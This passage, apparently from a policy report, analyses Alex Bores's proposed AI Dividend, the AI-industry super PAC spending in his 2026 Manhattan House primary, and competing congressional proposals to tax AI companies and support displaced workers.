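The OpenResearch results give Casar some support. If people mainly turned the money into leisure and felt no better after a year, cash is unlikely to replace the other things they get from a job. Bores accepts part of this, and told Klein that a basic income is a very disappointing answer for people who find their dignity in work. The government has also created jobs quickly before. The Civil Works Administration, a New Deal program that hired people directly, started in November 1933 and employed about four million by January, though the grants in Casar's bill would take longer.

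The main objection to funding jobs is their cost. At $75,000 a job, the $270 billion needed to pay every adult $1,000 would fund 3.6 million jobs. Employing all 14 million people out of work in the severe scenario would cost more than $1 trillion a year. Some of them could not take the jobs anyway because they are ill, live too far away or care for a relative.

People who receive cash can also keep working. Most employed recipients in the OpenResearch trial kept their jobs, and the Alaska dividend did not measurably change the share of people employed. *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* quotes Bores's memo, which describes his plan as "expanding freedom and choice." But anyone starting a business would need far more than $1,000 a year. If AI has left few customers able to pay for human work, that freedom may be of little use, while Casar's program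 would at least provide a job.

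## The campaign and the money spent for and against Bores

Bores announced the AI Dividend nine weeks before his primary. Two groups of AI donors had already been fighting over his candidacy for months, and the race became one of the most expensive House primaries ever.

### An open seat in Manhattan

Jerry Nadler, a Democrat first elected to the House in 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. His district covers Midtown and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, according to Campbell and Wuthmann's *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (2026), so whoever won the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat.

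Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* lists four as leading in polls, fundraising and press coverage in April: Bores, Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway. Lasher, an assemblymember from the Upper West Side, had worked for Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Hochul. Schlossberg is a grandson of President Kennedy with a large social media following. Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, ran on impeaching President Trump. Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, 2026, and Bloomberg endorsed him on March 12, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026).

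Lasher and Bores largely agreed about regulating AI. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety law, and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios reported. Opponents of AI regulation therefore had little to gain from electing Lasher instead of Bores.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. It favors light regulation of AI and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir; Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

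Bores writes in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that he learned on November 16, 2025 that the group had made him its top target. Three weeks later it promised to spend at least $10 million against him. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act by then, but Hochul had not yet signed it.

Leading the Future says it supports regulation if Congress writes it instead of the states. It opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted the weaker version that became law. Bores writes that its founders publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, similarly told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the AI groups on both sides were partly signaling to other politicians what happens to people who push for regulation.

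Leading the Future attacked Bores through a subsidiary super PAC called Think Big. The Federal Election Commission's (FEC) *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) shows that Think Big spent $118,350 on independent expenditures, mostly advertising, in all of 2025. By mid-February 2026, it had spent ten times as much in Bores's race, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

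| Date | Total spent against Bores |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.1 million at most |
| February 13, 2026 | $1.2 million |
| March | $1.95 million |
| *April 20* | *Bores announces the AI Dividend* |
| June 9 | $6.5 million |
| After the primary | $8.2 million |

The campaign against Bores began five months before he announced the AI Dividend, so the plan cannot have caused it. His February platform mentioned a dividend, but Think Big was already spending against him by then.

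There is little sign that the plan made the attacks heavier. About three-quarters of the money came after March, but campaigns usually save most of their advertising for the last few weeks, when more voters are paying attention. Think Big also spent less than the $10 million its parent group had promised in December.

### How the published totals fit together

News reports give figures from $7.6 million to more than $40 million for the money in this race, largely because they measure different things.

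Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores shortly before the primary, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Gioino repeated the figure in Fortune in September as "more than $7.6 million," which was true but out of date. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page that tracks FEC filings, puts the final amount at $8.16 million. The $10 million in the title of Bores's article is the amount the group pledged, which is more than it spent. The $40 million figure covers all outside spending in the race, including the money that helped Bores and Lasher.

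| Purpose | Main spender | Main donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | Think Big | Leading the Future | $8.2 million |
| For Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC and several others | Public First Action, Chris Larsen | About $19 million |
| For Lasher | Stand for New York PAC | Michael Bloomberg | $10 million |
| Against Lasher | Not identified | Not identified | About $2 million by mid-June |

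These amounts total about $39 million, which matches the figure Campbell and Wuthmann took from FEC records on primary night. The match may be partly coincidence, because the $19 million could already include some of the advertising against Lasher.

The total for Bores is the least certain of the four. Rogelberg gives $19 million, while City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cites a Politico tally of around $18 million. Leading the Future claimed $21 million from five super PACs in a statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The group had an interest in a high figure and may have counted attacks on Lasher as support for Bores.

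Reports also differ on how much of the money came from the AI industry. Rogelberg's $27 million is the sum of the $19 million spent for Bores and the $8 million spent against him. Campbell and Wuthmann say only that AI executives funded more than $20 million. The difference may depend on how they classify donors such as Chris Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency but has also invested in Anthropic.

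Gioino calls the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, but the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) cites the advertising tracker AdImpact, which ranks it second on record, behind this year's Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district.

### Who paid for the support

Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards, led the effort for Bores. The group belongs to a network that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, created to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February. Carson told the Associated Press that the network had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed. If so, Anthropic supplied about 40 percent of the network's first $50 million.

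Much of the network's spending on Bores went through the Jobs and Democracy PAC. That PAC raised $20.7 million for races across the country, including $19.5 million from Public First groups, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the public often can't see who funded it, so nobody outside the network can say how much of Anthropic's money paid for advertisements about Bores.

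Larsen pledged $3.5 million of his own money, citing the threats to make examples of candidates. Another PAC supporting Bores wanted to turn Leading the Future's heavy spending into a reason to vote for him rather than try to match its budget, according to The American Prospect.

Anthropic gave company money, while the donor on the other side was OpenAI's president rather than the company itself, so headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic simplify the matter. OpenAI employees gave Bores's campaign $57,500 in 21 contributions, and Anthropic employees gave $186,000 in 56, according to Transformer's tracker as of early June. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave him about $113,000.

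By mid-June, outside groups had spent $9.5 million for Bores, $7.1 million against him and $8.7 million for Lasher, according to the Campaign Finance Dashboard, which compiles FEC data. If Rogelberg's figure of $19 million is right, outside spending for Bores doubled in the last week or two of the campaign. Bores's own campaign had reported raising only $2.9 million, so voters heard far more about him from outside groups than from his campaign.

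Bloomberg backed Lasher through the Stand for New York PAC, providing all $10 million of its money in two equal contributions, the second on May 14. By June 3 the group had spent $7.5 million on independent expenditures and $1.2 million on running costs, according to the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

### What the advertisements attacked

Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores's past work at Palantir, which many Democrats dislike for its contracts with immigration enforcement, and accused him of secretly serving the AI industry. They mostly didn't criticize his views on AI safety. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mocks the advertisements for accusing Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, of working for the companies that fought it. The Palantir attack was also odd, because Bores says he quit over the immigration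 work, and Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded the company.

The choice of subject makes sense for a super PAC trying to defeat Bores in Manhattan. The New Republic reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act in a June 2025 poll, so telling voters that Bores wanted to regulate AI would probably have helped him.

Attacking the dividend would have carried a similar risk, because Leading the Future would have had to tell Democratic voters that Bores wanted AI companies to pay for checks to ordinary Americans. None of the accounts of the advertisements describes an ad that mentioned the plan. Some leaflet may have mentioned it in passing, given more than $8 million of television, digital and mail advertising, but the dividend was clearly not a main line of attack.

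Bores's opponents also criticized his donors. Fortune (2026) reported that in an early-June debate, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's money while benefiting from Anthropic's and a crypto billionaire's. Schlossberg told Bores that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores replied that the fight was over whether to regulate powerful companies, and that teachers, technology workers and progressive activists had joined his side.

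This was a fair point for his opponents to raise. Bores was proposing to tax frontier AI companies and take warrants in them, and one of those companies, Anthropic, was the best-known donor behind the groups supporting him. But the donation is weak evidence that he would have gone easy on the company. The AI Dividend would have taken a share of Anthropic's revenue and diluted its owners' stakes, and Bores announced it after Anthropic had given the $20 million.

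Bores did not make the dividend his closing argument. In an article about the super PACs, published a week before the primary, he warned that tens of millions of workers face displacement and called for laws to protect their power. He did not mention direct payments, a token tax or warrants.

### The result

Lasher won on June 23, 2026 with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Schlossberg got 11 percent, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and Conway 6 percent. City & State reported Lasher's lead as roughly four points with 98 percent of ballot scanners counted.

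In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues on protecting children, jobs or the environment from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat. Bores told his supporters that they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten."

### Why Bores lost

Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, and he lost by four points. Several other factors could explain his loss at least as well as the spending does.

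Lasher had the support of the governor and of Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, for whom he had once worked. He also had a strong base on the Upper West Side, which Nadler had represented for more than three decades and Lasher represented in the Assembly. Bores's Assembly district was on the East Side. Voters on both sides of Central Park saw the same television commercials, so precinct results could help separate the effect of local loyalties from that of advertising. A large gap between the two neighborhoods would suggest that local loyalties mattered a lot.

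Bloomberg's $10 million may also explain Lasher's win. It was more than Think Big spent against Bores, and it paid for messages telling voters why they should choose Lasher. Kovacevich notes that people had expected Lasher to win anyway.

The crowded field may also have affected the result. About 26 percent of voters chose neither Lasher nor Bores, and they could not list a second choice because New York City uses ranked-choice voting in primaries for city offices but not for Congress. Bores would have needed the support of about 58 percent of those voters to overtake Lasher. That is possible, but nothing about Schlossberg's or Conway's campaigns suggests that their supporters favored him so heavily.

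The attacks on Bores may have helped him, though he still lost. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future said nothing to celebrate the loss. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI.

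Calvin's group sides with Bores, but an early poll gives Calvin's view some support. Public First Action shared the poll with Transformer in March for the article *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. By then, the Leading the Future network had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, and the main pro-safety group had spent about $600,000 supporting him.

| Candidate | March poll | Primary result |
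|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 19% | 39% |
| Bores | 20% | 35% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 11% |
| Conway | 13% | 6% |
| Others and undecided | 30% | 9% |

If Bores did start in single digits, he at least doubled his support while most of the outside advertising about him was negative. The attacks made him well known, and many Democrats presumably liked him more because of who opposed him. But little-known candidates often gain support once they start campaigning, and Bores had raised $2.2 million in 2025 to pay for his campaign. The poll also came from an organization that wanted him to win, and a one-point lead in any poll means little.

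Between March and the primary, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 20. Nearly all the money supporting Bores and most of the attacks on him came in those months, so comparing the two dates can't show what effect either had on its own. Voters who disliked the Palantir job or the Anthropic money may have moved to Lasher because of Think Big's advertisements, the debates or ordinary news coverage.

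Bores lost even though outside groups spent more than twice as much supporting him as attacking him, and nearly twice as much as Bloomberg spent on Lasher, so money alone probably did not decide the race. Advertising probably has diminishing returns at these amounts, and the last $5 million spent on a candidate voters already know may change very few votes.

### Did the loss frighten other politicians?

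A week before the primary, Bores predicted that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" on every statehouse and congressional office in the country. He had an incentive to make the race sound important, but the prediction was reasonable. A legislator in a less liberal district, without $19 million spent in their favor, might decide that AI regulation isn't worth the trouble.

So far the effect is hard to find. Casar introduced his token tax bill six weeks after the primary, and Warner introduced his data center bill sooner. Lasher, who beat Bores, had supported the same safety law and promised not to defer to the industry. Before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own group would win either way.

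Leading the Future gained little in policy from Bores's defeat, although it kept the most technically knowledgeable advocate of regulation out of Congress. Public First Action also fell short of its goal, which Kovacevich said was to be able to claim that it had elected a champion of AI regulation. He thought another contest like this was unlikely, because AI groups mostly back incumbents who would win anyway. Less visible effects are harder to rule out, since politicians who drop a bill for fear of a super PAC rarely say so.

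### One primary and the dividend

The result is very weak evidence of whether people want an AI Dividend. Voters were choosing a representative from eight candidates, and Bores had only recently added the plan to his platform. Reporters described debate arguments about his donors, not about the dividend. People could have voted for Lasher because of Nadler, or for Bores because of the RAISE Act, whatever they thought of the dividend and whether or not they had heard of it.

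AI was also a low priority for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. It had risen in importance more than any other issue, but housing costs, health care and Trump were probably on more people's minds. The dividend was also only one part of what Bores said about AI.

Even if the dividend had been the main issue, the 12th district would have been a poor place to test public support for it. The district is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Many residents own shares in AI companies, and many are office workers whose jobs AI might affect, so we could infer little from their reactions about how truck drivers in Ohio would see the plan. A victory for Bores would have been equally weak evidence that the country supported it.

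Pollsters could run a much better survey by describing the AI Dividend to a random half of a national sample, and extended unemployment benefits with the same cost to the other half. They should also tell people that the first payments might be very small, because support for "direct payments from AI companies" could be quite different from support for $11 a year.

### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027, before the 2028 elections, according to Gioino. The group plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there.

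Bores wants to unite the groups that Democrats already trust on AI behind a minimum set of policies. The approach comes from his experience with the RAISE Act, which a coalition of 55 organizations supported. He argues that voters already know what they think about Medicare or the Green New Deal but are still working out which questions to ask about AI. An organization that helps frame those questions now could have a lasting influence.

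Bores said seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which drew Washington's attention to AI safety. All of them were Democrats, though Bores said he would talk to anyone. This much interest in someone who had just lost a primary is evidence against the idea that his defeat had made AI a subject to avoid.

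Who Decides does not seem to be a campaign for the AI Dividend. Gioino paraphrases Bores as saying it will help its partners develop their own agendas "rather than hand them one." The dividend would join the shared platform only if those partners wanted it, and they may disagree. A labor union might prefer Casar's jobs program, for example, while a children's safety group might have no opinion on either. As evidence of public support for his cause, Bores cites the 80 percent of Americans who he says want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Neither figure measures support for taxing AI companies and sending people the money.

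## Whether Congress should act now, and whether it can

Bores wants Congress to pass the AI Dividend before AI does much damage to employment. He argues that the "window for creative policy" will close after many people have lost their jobs and a few companies have grown very rich. Critics reply that mass displacement has not happened and that writing rules for it now would do harm.

### The case for waiting

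Bunn and Muresiano call forecasts about AI and the labor market "pure speculation." They point out that labor-saving technology transformed work over the past century while workers' share of national income stayed roughly stable. In 2025, American employers hired about 63 million people, and about as many quit, retired or lost their jobs. Goldman's June estimate of a net 132,000 jobs lost to AI per year is about 0.2 percent of those departures. But heavy turnover can hide a loss of good jobs, because a programmer who becomes a delivery driver still counts as a hire.

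They cite Loudoun County, Virginia, as an example of existing taxes capturing some of AI's gains. The county lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025, partly because data centers there pay so much property tax. This helps the county's residents, but not workers laid off elsewhere.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* concedes that AI could one day shrink the labor income that supplies most federal revenue. But it argues that nobody knows enough about that future to rewrite the tax code for it now, and that people will have time to retrain because the change will be gradual. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, likewise told Bloomberg Government that he doubts AI will displace workers faster than the country can handle.

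Some skeptics would still act now, but only in ways that make sense whatever effect AI has. Muresianu suggests better unemployment insurance and better tax treatment of worker training. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, describes a plan by Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, who reject both a basic income and government stakes in AI companies. They would require AI developers to share data on how people use their models, and they would pay firms to keep hiring junior staff. The subsidy would be worth having even if AI threatened few jobs, as long as the firms made their recruits more productive.

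### What waiting would cost

The trigger addresses critics' objections to the payments, since a well-drafted law would allow no checks unless mass displacement occurred. But the critics object mainly to new taxes, which would probably start much earlier. Bores hasn't given a date for the token tax, though his warning about a closing window makes little sense if Congress passes the tax but doesn't put it into effect.

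| Part of the plan | Cost of waiting three years | Cost of starting now if AI takes few jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent token tax | About $21 billion, if AI sales double every year | Slightly more expensive AI |
| Warrants | A higher strike price | Dilution for shareholders if the companies soar |
| Less depreciation for data centers | Much of the revenue, which comes early | Slightly less investment |
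| Payments | None, if Congress can act quickly later | None |

Delay matters least for the token tax. The $21 billion comes to $78 per adult, and at that rate of growth the tax would raise more than $21 billion in the fourth year alone.

Warrants are different because their strike price depends on when the government takes them. Suppose Congress takes warrants on 10 percent of the $2 trillion company now, with a strike price of twice its current value. If the company grows to $20 trillion, the public gains $1.45 trillion. If Congress waits until the company is worth $6 trillion and uses the same rule, the public gains half as much at $20 trillion. If the company reaches only $10 trillion, the public gains $545 billion from the early warrants and nothing from the later ones. Congress could make up for the delay by demanding more warrants or a lower strike price, but the owners would then lose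 more at the outset and fight harder.

The current tax code already affects the AI industry, so waiting is not neutral. Ramzanali argues that tax preferences help fund the AI boom and that the boom contributes little public revenue in return.

Bores's political prediction is harder to assess. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections, and they will have more to spend if the companies become very profitable. But Congress has taxed a rich and powerful industry before. In 1980, after oil prices soared, it passed a windfall profit tax on domestic crude oil, which it repealed in 1988. Public anger can grow along with an industry's wealth, so a tax on AI might become easier to pass.

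Congress can also send money quickly in an emergency, as it did in spring 2020. That weakens the case for deciding on payments years ahead, but the pandemic hit the whole country within weeks. If AI displaced accountants one year and paralegals the next, Congress might never feel it had to act. An automatic trigger would be most useful in that situation.

Bores is right about the warrants but less convincing about the token tax. Congress could meet Reason's demand for flexibility by making the tax expire after ten years unless a later Congress renewed it.

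### Where the AI companies stand

Bores said that support from AI companies would show whether they believed their own warnings about jobs. News reports on his plan do not name any company that backed it. But the heads of the two best-known AI developers have proposed ideas that overlap with his.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January that the inequality he expects would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds," according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He also warned billionaires that they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they did not support a good version.

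Amodei was more specific in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He called for better data on displacement and for incentives to keep people employed. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also committed $200 million, part of it for research trials of promising policies.

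This is quite close to the AI Dividend, since payments depend on a condition and AI companies help fund them. But a permanent fall in the demand for labor is a stricter condition than any of Bores's three, and economists might need years to agree that it had happened. An earlier list of policy ideas from Anthropic includes taxing automation, but only once large parts of the workforce are losing jobs or pay. A government that followed that schedule would have no money in the fund when the first payments were due.

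As Saunders describes it, OpenAI's policy paper proposes a national fund that would own a share of the whole AI economy, with initial money from AI companies. Sam Altman, who once helped fund a large trial of cash payments, now says that cash "will not be enough" and prefers what he calls "universal basic wealth." A fund like this would give people a share of AI's gains whether or not anyone lost a job. A fund that owned businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it would also keep its value better than Bores's warrants if AI became cheap.

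Saunders worries most that the companies causing the disruption are designing the compensation for it. He argues that workers won the New Deal through strikes and votes, whereas companies that give compensation as a gift can withdraw it. He acknowledges a strong counterexample in Germany's social insurance, which Bismarck created from above in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, and which lasted. He thinks the difference is whether the government can hold the companies to the bargain.

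Bores's test of sincerity is poor. Altman said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, so he could honestly decline to support an insurance policy against it. A company could also endorse a plan with no tax rates without committing to pay anything. A better test would be which companies support or lobby against a bill that specifies a rate, such as the 3 percent tax in H.R. 10044.

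### The rival proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills on AI and jobs, many of which would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). None of the main proposals combines taxes on AI with automatic cash payments to everyone.

| Sponsor | Where the money would come from | What it would fund | Status |
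|---|---|---|---|
| Casar (H.R. 10044) | AI tokens or revenue | Jobs and training | Referred to two House committees |
| Sanders (S. 4825) | Half the stock of large AI companies | Direct payments and public services | Introduced in June; no co-sponsors by late September |
| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Unemployment benefits and job programs | Introduced in September without co-sponsors |
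| Warren | Data centers' energy use, wealth and corporate profits | Health care, jobs and education | Outlined in a May op-ed |
| Wyden | Data center operators | Unemployment insurance and retraining | Draft text released in October |

#### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, introduced his bill on September 24, 2026. It would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms to finance a fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Congress would lend the fund $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time, so that it would not start empty. Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes might raise.

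The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous pay for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $65,000 a year would get about $940 a week, or $24,400 over the full period. If the fund paid the full benefit, $30 billion would support about 1.2 million people. That is more than enough for AI's present effect on jobs. But in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, about 14 million fewer people would be working, and the money would cover less than a tenth of that number.

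Kelly would also pay for training and service programs that lead to jobs requiring human judgment, trust and physical presence. This seems more sensible than training people for the jobs in demand today, although nobody can be sure which jobs will still need a person in ten years.

#### Warren's energy tax

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would put an excise tax on data centers' energy use. An electricity meter is much easier to audit than a token count, and a company can't redefine a kilowatt-hour. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $1.8 billion that year, and would raise more now because the industry has grown.

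However, the meter can't separate AI from email or video streaming, so everyone who uses those services would help pay the tax. The tax would also fall as chips became more efficient, even if the same AI systems were replacing more people. It suits Warren's concern about the burden of data centers better than it suits a dividend based on AI's profits.

#### Wyden's benefits bill

Wyden's proposal has the strongest political backing. Its co-sponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, Warren, and Michael Bennet of Colorado. According to the Senate Finance Committee, the proposal would create "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI, and a jobseeker's allowance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including gig workers. Depending on its terms, the allowance might also help graduates who never got a first job.

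Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, unemployment would reach only about 6 percent, because most of the 14 million people would have left the labor force and would not count as unemployed. AI alone would therefore not trigger 52 weeks of benefits nationwide. The bill's other provisions would matter more to most of the workers Bores has in mind.

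### What the public wants

Many Americans dislike AI, but most of the recent evidence is about the technology or its data centers, not a dividend. In August, Gallup found that 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete. Saunders cites an NBC poll that asked people how they felt about various political subjects. AI's net rating was lower than the Democratic Party's and just above Immigration and Customs Enforcement's.

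Voters considered 47 ballot measures on data centers in 2026, most of them restrictions on construction. *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?* (Weidinger, 2026) reports that tiny Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where voters favored the side that would allow construction. These results suggest that taxes on data centers could be popular, but people who object to noise or higher electricity bills do not necessarily want the federal government to send everyone a check.

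Two older polls asked about cash more directly. In 2018, Gallup asked whether people supported a universal basic income to help Americans who lose their jobs because of AI, without specifying an amount, and 48 percent did. In 2020, the Pew Research Center asked about the federal government paying every adult citizen roughly $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. The question did not mention job losses from AI, and 45 percent were in favor, with 54 percent opposed. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and neither asked about a small payment that would grow with AI revenue, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to Bores's plan today.

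### The votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI seemed to have decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Every bill in the table will expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

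Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, so he will not be in Congress to introduce his plan. Lasher largely agrees with him about regulating AI, but that does not commit Lasher to a dividend. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. By late September, the party still had no common plan for AI's economic effects.

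#### Committees

The Constitution requires tax bills to begin in the House, where the Ways and Means Committee would handle the token tax, the depreciation changes and probably the payments. The Senate Finance Committee, which Wyden is in line to lead, has similar responsibilities. Wyden has already drafted his own bill to address AI job losses. Bores's supporters would probably do better to add parts of the dividend to that bill than to compete with it. For example, they could ask Wyden to put part of the data center tax into a reserve for later payments.

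Training, oversight of AI and perhaps the warrants would involve other committees. Each committee could delay the plan or rewrite its part, which is a good reason to split the plan into several bills.

#### Sixty votes or a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats before the election, so they would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 on their own.

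Republican support looks limited. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if Congress taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad." But one or two Republican votes would be enough only if Democrats already held close to 60 Senate seats.

Congress could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority. Democrats used it for the $1,400 pandemic payments in 2021, and Republicans used it in 2025 to restore full bonus depreciation. Both houses must first agree on a budget resolution. Senators can then object to any provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose. Overriding the objection takes 60 votes.

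The token tax, the depreciation changes and the direct payments would probably qualify for reconciliation. Money for AI oversight could pass too, but safety rules for AI companies probably could not. The warrants might qualify as a tax that companies pay in securities, though their uncertain value would make the revenue hard to estimate. A ban on the government using its shareholder votes could look incidental to the budget. Reconciliation can't change Social Security, which would probably rule out cutting that part of the payroll tax. Congress could instead give employers an income tax credit for hiring.

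A reconciliation bill also must not increase deficits after the period it covers, usually ten years. The dividend should meet that test if the law limited payments to what the fund had collected. A large advance from the Treasury in a later year might cause it to fail.

#### Trump's signature

President Trump can veto a reconciliation bill like any other, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. He signed the 2025 law that restored bonus depreciation, so he would have to reverse his own policy to accept that part of Bores's plan. He seems no more likely to accept a new tax on AI companies.

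Trump has been friendlier to public ownership. In June, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies, and that he himself preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution usually means changing who earns or owns things in the first place, instead of taxing some people later and paying others. Warrants could fit that description, especially if each American personally held a share of them.

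But the administration doesn't always oppose checks. In November 2025, Trump promised to send most Americans at least $2,000 from tariff revenue. An agreement on stakes in AI companies is therefore possible, though Saunders expects the left to want the proceeds spent on public services such as child care, and the right to prefer unconditional payments like Alaska's. Democrats would also hesitate to let Trump choose the companies or manage the shares.

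If Trump rejects the taxes, the earliest realistic date for the whole plan is 2029, under a new president. A two-year delay would lose little token tax revenue at today's sales, but it could make the warrants much less valuable.
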